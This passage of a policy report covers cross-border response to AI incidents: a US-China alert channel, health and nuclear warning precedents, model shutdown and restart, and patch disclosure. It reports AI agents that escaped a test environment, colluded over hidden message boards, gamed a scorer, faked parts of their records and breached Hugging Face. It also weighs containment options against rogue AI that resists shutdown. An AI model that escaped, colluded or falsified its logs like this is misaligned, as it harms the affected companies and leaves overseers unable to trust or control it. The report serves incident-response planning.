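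Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams that work across borders, most likely hosted by the international network of institutes. The teams would start with allies that already share intelligence, such as members of the G7 or Five Eyes. That is the quickest way to get a team working, but it leaves China out.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of incidents that could threaten national security. A Hong Kong report on the same meeting, 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, quotes Bessent on an emergency hotline and on risks including runaway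 agents and non-state groups. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that week.

The US and Chinese governments published slightly different texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue", a channel "for AI incidents" and an exchange "in November 2026".

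"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so both sides probably mean the same thing. But many researchers use the term only for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that no such system was involved.

Both texts leave out nearly everything a duty officer would need. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists four open matters: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do when one side fails to report. It adds that the two countries first need a common definition of a major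 risk. Observers on both sides have found the same gaps, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the obstacle is unfinished work more than disagreement over the channel's purpose.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the plan with the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War to reduce the chance of accidental escalation. She advises against judging it as arms control, since it has no enforcement or verification and limits nobody's AI. By the standard of those measures, a channel could be worth having even if it only let one government explain that an attack came from an escaped agent and not from its army. The channel would not start a synchronised response unless the two sides added one.

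Channels between the US and Chinese governments have failed before. In 1999, as Lim and Kok recall, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A line between two permanent offices, with named staff on duty, would be more likely to survive such a change than one between political appointees.

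The plan also leaves out companies. An American developer would first have to warn the federal government, and no federal law sets a general deadline for doing so. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could act before the federal government and build trust. This is somewhat plausible because California already receives incident reports, but the state could not represent the country in an emergency.

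It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share testing methods and create the direct alert channel at a dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention the alert channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, but either way the two countries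 have only agreed to build the channel.

### Two older warning systems

Governments are already required to warn each other about epidemics and nuclear accidents. Both sets of rules settle questions that the US-China texts leave open, and each was shaped by a well-known failure.

Under the International Health Regulations, a warning passes through these steps:

1. National officials assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, using the criteria described in the previous section.
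2. If the event may be an international emergency, they notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.
3. The WHO can also pick up unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
4. The WHO's director-general takes advice from a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency.
5. The WHO recommends measures, which governments may ignore.

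A government can therefore take three days and still be on time. The WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak without a formal notice, when its office in China found a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission on 31 December 2019. It asked the government for information on 1 January. Chinese officials supplied details on 3 January, according to the WHO's timeline. The director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after the expert committee first met and failed to agree.

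The delay in Wuhan would have been longer under a system that relied only on governments to report outbreaks. Because the WHO may act on a web page or a news report, a government gains less by staying silent. An AI channel could easily copy this rule by letting either side ask about suspicious activity and giving the other a day to answer.

The nuclear system is simpler. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April. On the morning of the 28th, workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station set off radiation alarms, and the Swedes worked out that the contamination had come from abroad. The Soviet government made its first public announcement that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

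The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "forthwith", and then supply details that help others protect themselves. Every party names a contact point that is available at all times. The IAEA passes information on, but nobody declares an emergency on behalf of all countries, and each country chooses its own response.

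| Step | Health regulations | Nuclear convention | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Event that may be an international emergency | Release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
| First assessment | National officials, within 48 hours | State where the accident happened | Undefined |
| Deadline for notice | 24 hours after the assessment | "Forthwith" | Undefined |
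| Recipient | WHO | Affected states and the IAEA | The other government |
| Can outsiders start an inquiry? | Yes, the WHO can ask for verification | Affected states can ask for more information | Undefined |
| Who declares an emergency? | WHO director-general | Nobody | Undefined |

The trigger in the nuclear convention covers releases that are only likely, so a state must warn its neighbours before anyone is harmed, which would suit AI well. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after someone has been injured. The convention's requirement to notify "forthwith" is less helpful, because a government under pressure can always decide that it needs to check the facts first. The convention also makes notification of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, and states would very likely want the same exception for military AI.

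Notification systems for nuclear accidents and AI incidents cannot force a government to admit that one has happened. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to harm people's health. No state acknowledged that it was the source, but scientists could use wind data to estimate where the cloud came from. An escaped AI agent leaves traces mainly in the logs of private companies, so a country that suspected a rival of concealing an escape would need help from cloud providers to check. Detecting an escape the way Europe detected the ruthenium would first require building an AI equivalent of the monitoring stations.

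### Powers that activate automatically

A timely warning is wasted if the recipient has no power to act on it, or has to spend the first day looking for a power to use. Chatham House proposes automatic emergency powers that would let officials quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict their operations and activate international channels. It bases its argument on earlier crises, in which the harm often depended on the speed of the response.

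Automatic activation would also make it easier for a government to act before others do. A minister who applies a rule that parliament has already passed has less to explain if the alarm proves false. Companies would also have less opportunity to lobby for delay.

Whoever decides when an emergency exists also controls the powers that come with it, and could abuse them. A government could stretch the definition of an emergency to punish a developer that had displeased it, or to silence a chatbot that spread unwelcome news. It could use urgent data requests to read people's conversations, or forget to end the emergency. If an order is as vague as Anthropic said the June order was, the company would struggle to prove that the government's concern is mistaken.

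Chatham House proposes three safeguards: outside scrutiny, limits that courts can enforce, and strict transparency. It does not work out the details, but the existing systems suggest some. The triggers could be public and narrow, like the health regulations' list of diseases that always require notice. A safety institute could certify that a trigger had been met, so that the minister who gives the order is not the person who declares the emergency. The order could include written reasons and lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it.

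Requiring a judge to approve the order beforehand would offer better protection, but could use up the hours that the power was meant to save. That delay is easier to justify when a mistake can't be undone. If officials pause a hosted model for three days by mistake, its developer loses money and angers customers, but the service comes back. A court can't restore users' privacy after officials mistakenly collect a million private conversations. It would therefore make sense to let a short pause start automatically, but to require prior approval for any demand for users' data beyond what responders need to trace the model.

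A permanent withdrawal should not be automatic either, because the pause gives officials time to hear the developer and run further tests before they decide. Governments could also promise to compensate companies for a pause that turns out to be unjustified. This would make ministers more cautious about ordering a pause on weak evidence, and would make an engineer's early warning less costly for the company that has to pass it on.

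## Restricting, shutting down and restarting models

A government that orders a three-day pause depends on engineers to carry it out, and they have options besides switching the model off completely. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a model after release. They call these deployment corrections and suggest combining them to suit the danger.

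| Kind | What the developer can do | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| User limits | Block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones | OpenAI limits access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | Companies routinely cap usage, mostly to manage demand |
| Capability limits | Filter answers, reduce how much text the model can handle at once, stop customers from retraining it | Commercial models block many requests that involve attack code |
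| Use limits | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other tools | Companies' terms of use forbid some applications |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 |

In one of their invented cases, a company raises the number of requests customers can send each hour, making it practical to run agents on its model for long periods. Journalists then discover that such agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and improving its tracking.

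The other case ends in a full withdrawal. Attackers use a leaked model to get past a second company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping approved customers online but decides that the attackers could break into their accounts too.

By late 2026, AI companies had used all five kinds of correction in some form, though often for commercial reasons or before release. OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

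Companies have found it harder to restrict a model for only some users. The US order of June 2026 concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Restricting one group works only if the company can tell who belongs to it, and O'Brien and colleagues had warned that people who use a model through someone else's application are hard to identify.

Some newer tools are more selective. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a company's entire account. The product blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems, and MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

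The operator still has to know which agent to stop. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time.

### Shutting a model down, step by step

A full shutdown involves much more than closing a website:

1. Stop access. The developer refuses new requests and cancels the keys that customers' software uses to reach the model. This can take minutes.
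2. Stop serving. Engineers shut down the programs that run the model. A large model runs on many machines, often in several places, so there is no single plug to pull.
3. Stop internal runs. The company halts training, tests and any agents that its own staff use. A model that customers can no longer reach may still be working inside the company.
4. Secure the weights. Staff move them to restricted storage, remove other copies and change the encryption keys. They have to include checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and any models derived from the original.
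5. Preserve evidence. Investigators copy logs, transcripts and disks so that they can later establish what happened.
6. Move dependent services to a fallback. Customers switch to an older model, another supplier or human staff.

Engineers cannot leave the last two steps until the end. Wiping a compromised server before copying it destroys the evidence, and a hospital that relies on the model needs its fallback as soon as access stops. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to arrange fallbacks in advance and to tell customers in their contracts which restrictions the developer may impose.

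A synchronised response makes fallbacks harder to arrange. A customer who plans to switch to a rival's model in an emergency can't do so if the rival's model stops at the same time. An older model may also share the flaw that prompted the shutdown. Hospitals and power companies would need a fallback that doesn't depend on any of the models that might stop together, which in some cases means keeping enough trained people to do the work by hand.

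These dependencies also make companies slower to act. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, both before many customers had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of products use, especially if safety-conscious companies lose customers to less careful ones.

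### Who can reach each copy

The developer can carry out every step only for a model it hosts itself. Many models are also sold through cloud providers, and some are free to download.

| Step | Hosted by the developer | Resold through a cloud provider | Open-weight model | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop access and serving | Developer | Provider, or the developer if it has kept control | Each person or company running a copy | Whoever owns the hardware, once somebody finds it |
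| Secure the weights | Developer | Developer and provider | Nobody | Police may seize one copy but cannot rule out others |
| Preserve evidence | Developer | Provider, which may hold the only full logs | Each operator that keeps logs | Owner of the hardware, or police |
| Arrange a fallback | Developer and customer | Provider and customer, often with another model from the same catalogue | Each operator | Not needed |

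When a cloud provider resells a model, its contract with the developer determines how fast the developer can act. If only the provider can stop the service, customers may continue to use the model through the provider after the developer announces its withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over access, take special care when partners hold the weights, and ensure that partners adopt the same emergency procedures. A synchronised response would have to include cloud providers as full participants.

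The plan excludes open-weight models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". For example, restrictions on Kimi K3.1 Pro would be hard to enforce because the Chinese company Moonshot, which released the model on 23 October 2026, made its weights public on 4 November.

Suppose testers now discovered a serious danger in the model. Moonshot could close its own hosted service, take down the download page, and ask cloud providers and file-sharing sites to do the same. It could not reach a copy on a private server or a renamed, modified version. Most businesses would probably comply with a recall, but the people most likely to ignore it include those who want the dangerous ability. Announcing the recall might prompt more people to download the model before the page disappeared.

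Controlling hardware might stop copies of a model that the developer cannot reach. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need to withstand determined attempts to get around them. Countries would also have to ensure that all of the most advanced chips included it. Chips already in use would be unaffected unless their makers could add the mechanism to them.

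### How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded to the break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented test of these steps. OpenAI was testing models on cybersecurity tasks when its agents escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The table gives a timeline of the response, based mainly on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people noticed or did |
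|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test; the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service; it takes the service offline and cancels their credentials |
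| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and removes an intruder that it cannot identify |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice and says that it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual activity in its own systems |
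| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations; OpenAI blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the model family responsible has stopped and that its weights are locked down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same family |

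Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it used AI to pick out the attack from routine security alerts. The company then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, without knowing whose agents it was dealing with.

Hugging Face asked several commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The defenders therefore benefited from a model that nobody could withdraw. If a synchronised response restricted all hosted models, investigators would need an exemption or a model they could run themselves.

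A search for stolen credentials led OpenAI and Hugging Face to connect their investigations four days after Hugging Face's public notice. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records.

A government would have wanted the same information before contacting other countries. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advising the US president on a cyberattack by rogue agents found they needed to attribute the attack before they could shape an international response. A shared register of suspicious credentials and server names could have saved OpenAI and Hugging Face some of those four days.

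Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July, the day of the alert. OpenAI has since paired its monitoring with the 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity.

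OpenAI stopped the test within about a day of recognising the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. Finding every copy of the model took much longer. OpenAI found one version on 29 July, six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. In a synchronised response, other companies might have accepted that report in good faith and believed that the danger had passed.

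OpenAI disclosed the breach to Hugging Face and to the maker of the compromised internal software, and then to the public. Its duty to tell governments is less clear. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, but that cooperation depended on the two companies already doing business together and wanting to help.

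### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its offices, where they worked for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

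The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A response plan that treats each agent as a separate fault would miss part of the problem, because stopping one agent leaves its discoveries available to the rest. Responders also have to cut the channel the agents use to communicate.

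In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had also faked part of its own record, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than investigators, but such fakes could mislead anyone who relies only on an AI system's account of its actions. Investigators can check that account against network logs and the victim's own records, as long as the agents cannot alter those too.

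The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded both OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The findings are strong evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but they do not show whether OpenAI responded well or has fixed the problem.

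### When one company cannot contain the system

OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled the computers their models ran on. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for catastrophic cases in which the developer may not have that control. He divides containment into three classes by how much infrastructure responders have to disrupt. He also separates accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

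| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an AI system that resists | Collateral harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolation, checkpoints that need human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against it | Disruption of one data centre at most |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, limits on computing power | Shutdown of computing clusters, cloud regions or networks; disabling of robots | Widespread loss of digital services, possibly broken supply chains |
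| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production | Loss of medical care, food and water that could affect billions of people |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher prefers circuit breakers that reset quickly, because the danger often ends when the systems stop interacting. Against an AI system that resists, he wants officials to escalate in deliberate steps and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He would generally not automate Class 2 measures, since a false alarm could itself kill many people. They require very high confidence and approval at the most senior political level, but he acknowledges that officials may not be able to reach that confidence quickly.

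The response to the Hugging Face break-in stayed at the scale of Class 0, although it involved several companies. The hypothetical agent in three countries would be harder to classify. A cloud provider and a university might each have to clear a few machines, without closing a network or a region. Gruetzemacher thinks that an emergency too large for one data centre would probably require closing far more than two or three, so he does not plan in detail for cases in between. A synchronised response looks most practical when a few organisations in different countries take targeted action, because this could prevent a larger shutdown with only modest disruption.

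Class 1 also assumes that the AI system depends on infrastructure that authorities can find and control. If the system had spread to consumers' devices, closing data centres might not stop it and would still hurt the data centres' other users. Governments could reduce the harm from a shutdown by preparing backup power and reserves of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher argues that these preparations would also make leaders more willing to act, because they would know the country could cope.

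### RAND's three global options

Writing for RAND, Vermeer (2025) assesses three extreme measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice, against an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity.

- Electromagnetic pulse: the United States would explode nuclear warheads at high altitude to damage electronics on the ground. If each explosion covered 100,000 square kilometres strongly enough, reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings might shield the computers while power grids failed, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.
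- Internet shutdown: engineers would disrupt the systems that direct traffic and disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables. The internet has no central switch, so many organisations in several countries would have to act together. Private links and satellites would probably keep some traffic moving, while hospitals, banks and emergency services lost connections that they need.
- Specialised AI: one program might compete with the rogue system for computing power, and another might hunt down and delete its copies. Both are speculative, and either could escape control itself.

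Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such a spread matters most. His study is good evidence against relying on one country to act alone. It is weaker evidence about coordinated action, because he excluded measures that need long negotiation and local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

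Gruetzemacher would use the AI hunters only after containment, when responders have more time to find hidden copies. He reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it, so his framework is not an independent check on its conclusions.

### Conditions for switching back on

Restarting too early can undo everything a shutdown achieved. This happened to OpenAI on a small scale in July. It resumed cybersecurity tests on the 7th, two days after discovering that agents controlled an internal service. Early the next day, agents again reached the internet without permission, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

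OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand why agents were cooperating. A restart agreement should therefore require the developer to identify the cause, including why the system tried to do what it did, because an AI system may look for another weakness once the software it exploited is repaired.

The developer then has to test the fix under conditions at least as hard as those in which the system failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test the company built to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during such tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is encouraging for customers, but a company that wants to measure a model's full hacking ability has to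 remove some of those protections.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That evidence is weaker, because the company improved its detection using what it learned from the same incident. A better test would use situations the developer had not seen. If a company knows the restart test in advance, it could train a model to pass without fixing the underlying problem.

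In principle, a developer can account for copies by listing every checkpoint and derived model, recording where each is stored, and confirming that none is running outside the agreed limits. Staff may have missed the version found on 29 July because it had attracted little traffic. An inventory kept up to date before an emergency would be more reliable than a search during one. Nobody can complete an inventory for a stolen or open-weight model, so an agreement that required every copy to be found might never allow a restart.

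Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and return when restrictions ease. In that case, governments might keep some restrictions when they restore services, or replace equipment they can no longer trust. Both would be expensive and justified only in the most serious cases.

An outside reviewer should also be satisfied before the model returns to service. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such a reviewer needs to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or examine the environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. A more thorough review would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

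METR had only some of this access in July and August. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted reviewers to have the powers and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The commenter suggested that if companies would not grant this voluntarily, legislators could require it above a predetermined level of severity. METR worried that being too demanding would discourage companies from inviting investigators. A legal duty would remove that worry, because companies could no longer keep reviewers out.

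The model can then return in stages. OpenAI began to re-enable work case by case, with limits on network access and closer monitoring. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. For a public model, the developer might first give access only to the outside reviewer and a few approved customers, with low limits on use. It could raise the limits if no new problem appeared within a fixed period, and go back a stage if one did. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis.

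Someone also needs the authority to approve each stage. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about which staff can stop a run and which can restart one. When several companies respond together, a developer should not have the final say on its own model, because the developer loses money every day the model is offline.

### Why companies need to know the way back

A company can estimate the cost of a pause only if it knows how the pause could end. Suppose each day offline costs the company $10 million and it expects a one-in-ten chance of an alarm in any year. If the restart process reliably takes 14 days, the expected cost is $14 million a year (0.1 × 14 × $10 million). If there are no restart terms and a pause is equally likely to last 14 or 180 days, the average pause is 97 days and the expected cost rises to $97 million a year, although the model is no more dangerous.

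Uncertainty also gives whoever controls the restart bargaining power. A government could keep a foreign competitor offline for commercial reasons, or demand a concession unrelated to safety. If an order is as vague as Anthropic said the June one was, the company that receives it cannot fix the fault or prove that it is fixed. Anyone who expects such treatment has a reason to oppose the agreement and, once it is in force, to keep quiet about incidents.

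A deadline for the reviewer's decision would be safer than a fixed limit on the length of a shutdown, which would let a dangerous model return merely because time had passed. Within 14 days, the reviewer would have to clear the model for the first stage of its restart or state which condition it had failed and what evidence would satisfy that condition. The shutdown could still be long, but its length would depend mainly on how long the repair took.

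In a synchronised response, many of the companies that stop may have models without the fault. The terms should let a company return early if its model passes an agreed test for that fault, even while the developer responsible is still looking for the cause. Otherwise, even the safest company would have to wait for the slowest investigation, which would give it good reason to refuse to join. Companies that return first do get a chance to win their rivals' customers, which hurts the company responsible but also rewards developers for building models that can pass the test.

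## Deploying patches together

A developer usually has to patch a model before bringing it back online, and rivals whose models share the flaw need a patch too. Patches for AI systems spread at a very different speed from patches for the ordinary software those systems have learned to attack, such as a web browser or the program that controls a water pump.

### Patching a model

Because a hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, customers get a patched version with their next request. The developer can choose among three methods:

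- New filters or instructions: engineers block certain requests and answers, or edit the hidden instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This can take a few hours. A hasty filter may also block people with a good reason to ask, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July 2026.
- Retraining: engineers adjust the weights so that the model itself behaves differently. This takes longer, because they have to check that the change has not damaged something else.
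- Rollback: engineers restore an earlier version. This is quick if the company has kept that version ready to run, but it only helps if the fault is new.

OpenAI used the first and third methods in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's own account, the correction went as follows:

1. Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began to release the update, and finished the next day.
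2. Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching how people used it, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its hidden instructions, which reduced the problem.
3. Monday 28 April: they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI had tested the update and the results looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured flattery. The company also went ahead even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The rollback therefore had no preset trigger. It was also an easy case, because one company owned the model, ran the servers and still had a better version to return to.

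Patching an open-weight model is much slower, because everyone who runs a copy has to choose to install the corrected weights.

### How researchers disclose a software flaw

The same difficulty affects nearly all software. A flaw in a widely used program may concern its maintainers (the people who look after the code, often volunteers), hundreds of companies that have built the program into their products, and millions of users. Security researchers have developed a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure to get a fix to these people before attackers learn of the flaw:

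1. Private report: the finder tells the maintainer and nobody else. If the maintainer doesn't answer, the finder can ask an outside coordinator to help.
2. Embargo: both sides keep the flaw secret for an agreed period.
3. Fix: the maintainer writes a patch and tests it, sometimes with the finder's help.
4. Joint release: if several products contain the flaw, their makers publish their patches at the same time, so that none of them exposes the others.
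5. Publication: the finder releases the technical details, so that other people can check the fix and look for similar flaws.

A deadline discourages the maintainer from leaving the flaw unfixed. For years the usual deadline was 90 days, but two organisations that find many flaws with AI shortened theirs in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's change in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero is a Google security team that now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic announced its own change three days later in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

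| | Project Zero | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others |
| Extra time for users to install a patch | None; previously up to 30 days | 30 days before full technical details; previously 45 |
| Flaw that attackers already use | Separate Google policy | 7 days |
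| Exceptions | Rare | Flaws that cannot be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure |

Anthropic's two reasons are that models can now help write fixes and that a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found with another. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each day of independently finding a flaw. The chance that the attacker finds it before the embargo ends is about 60% for a 90-day embargo (1 − 0.99⁹⁰) and about 26% for a 30-day one.

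But a shorter embargo helps only if the patch arrives before it ends. If the maintainer needs 60 days and the finder publishes after 30, attackers are certain to know about the flaw for a month before the patch. If the finder waits instead, attackers have a 45% chance of discovering it before the patch. Software companies made a similar objection to Project Zero, which is why the team is cutting its deadline in stages. They also feared that a tight deadline would lead companies to fix less serious flaws first, or that companies unable to meet it would stop trying. Anthropic has struggled with deadlines too. In November it still hadn't published some serious flaws that were past its existing 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

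Even a prompt fix leaves what Silvanovich calls the "patch gap", the time between a fix's release and its installation. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI has made this so fast that she considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that they can attack as soon as the patch appears.

### When several models share a weakness

AI models can share weaknesses even if their developers share no code. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues found strings of near-nonsense text that defeated the safety training of small open-weight models. The same strings also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*).

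The disclosure procedure has to change when the same attack works on several developers' models. The finder must first work out which models are affected, then tell all their developers before any of them acts. If one developer patches early, attackers who notice that the attack has stopped working there can try it on the other models. Developers can't copy one another's patches, because each model has different weights, but they could share the attack and a test for it, and each develop their own fix.

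A joint release has to wait for the slowest developer. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of finishing within 30 days, all five will be ready only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An agreement could instead have the developers that are ready release on the deadline while the others restrict the affected feature until their patches are ready. Project Zero encourages software companies to plan for similar measures, such as temporarily disabling the faulty part of a program.

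If one of the models is open-weight, some copies will never get the patch, so the developers can't wait for every copy to be updated before ending the embargo. They would have to choose a date by which enough copies had probably been updated.

### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far to fix software before AI-assisted attackers reach it is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, to scan their own code. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic then admitted more organisations, and in October it merged the project and another access scheme into three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

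Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone. Anthropic itself scans open-source software and reports flaws privately to the maintainers. Its public ledger of these reports gives outsiders a partial view of the results.

The security firm VulnCheck examined the ledger as of 2 November, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had 37,966 findings in total and listed 7,349 of them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

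| Status in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

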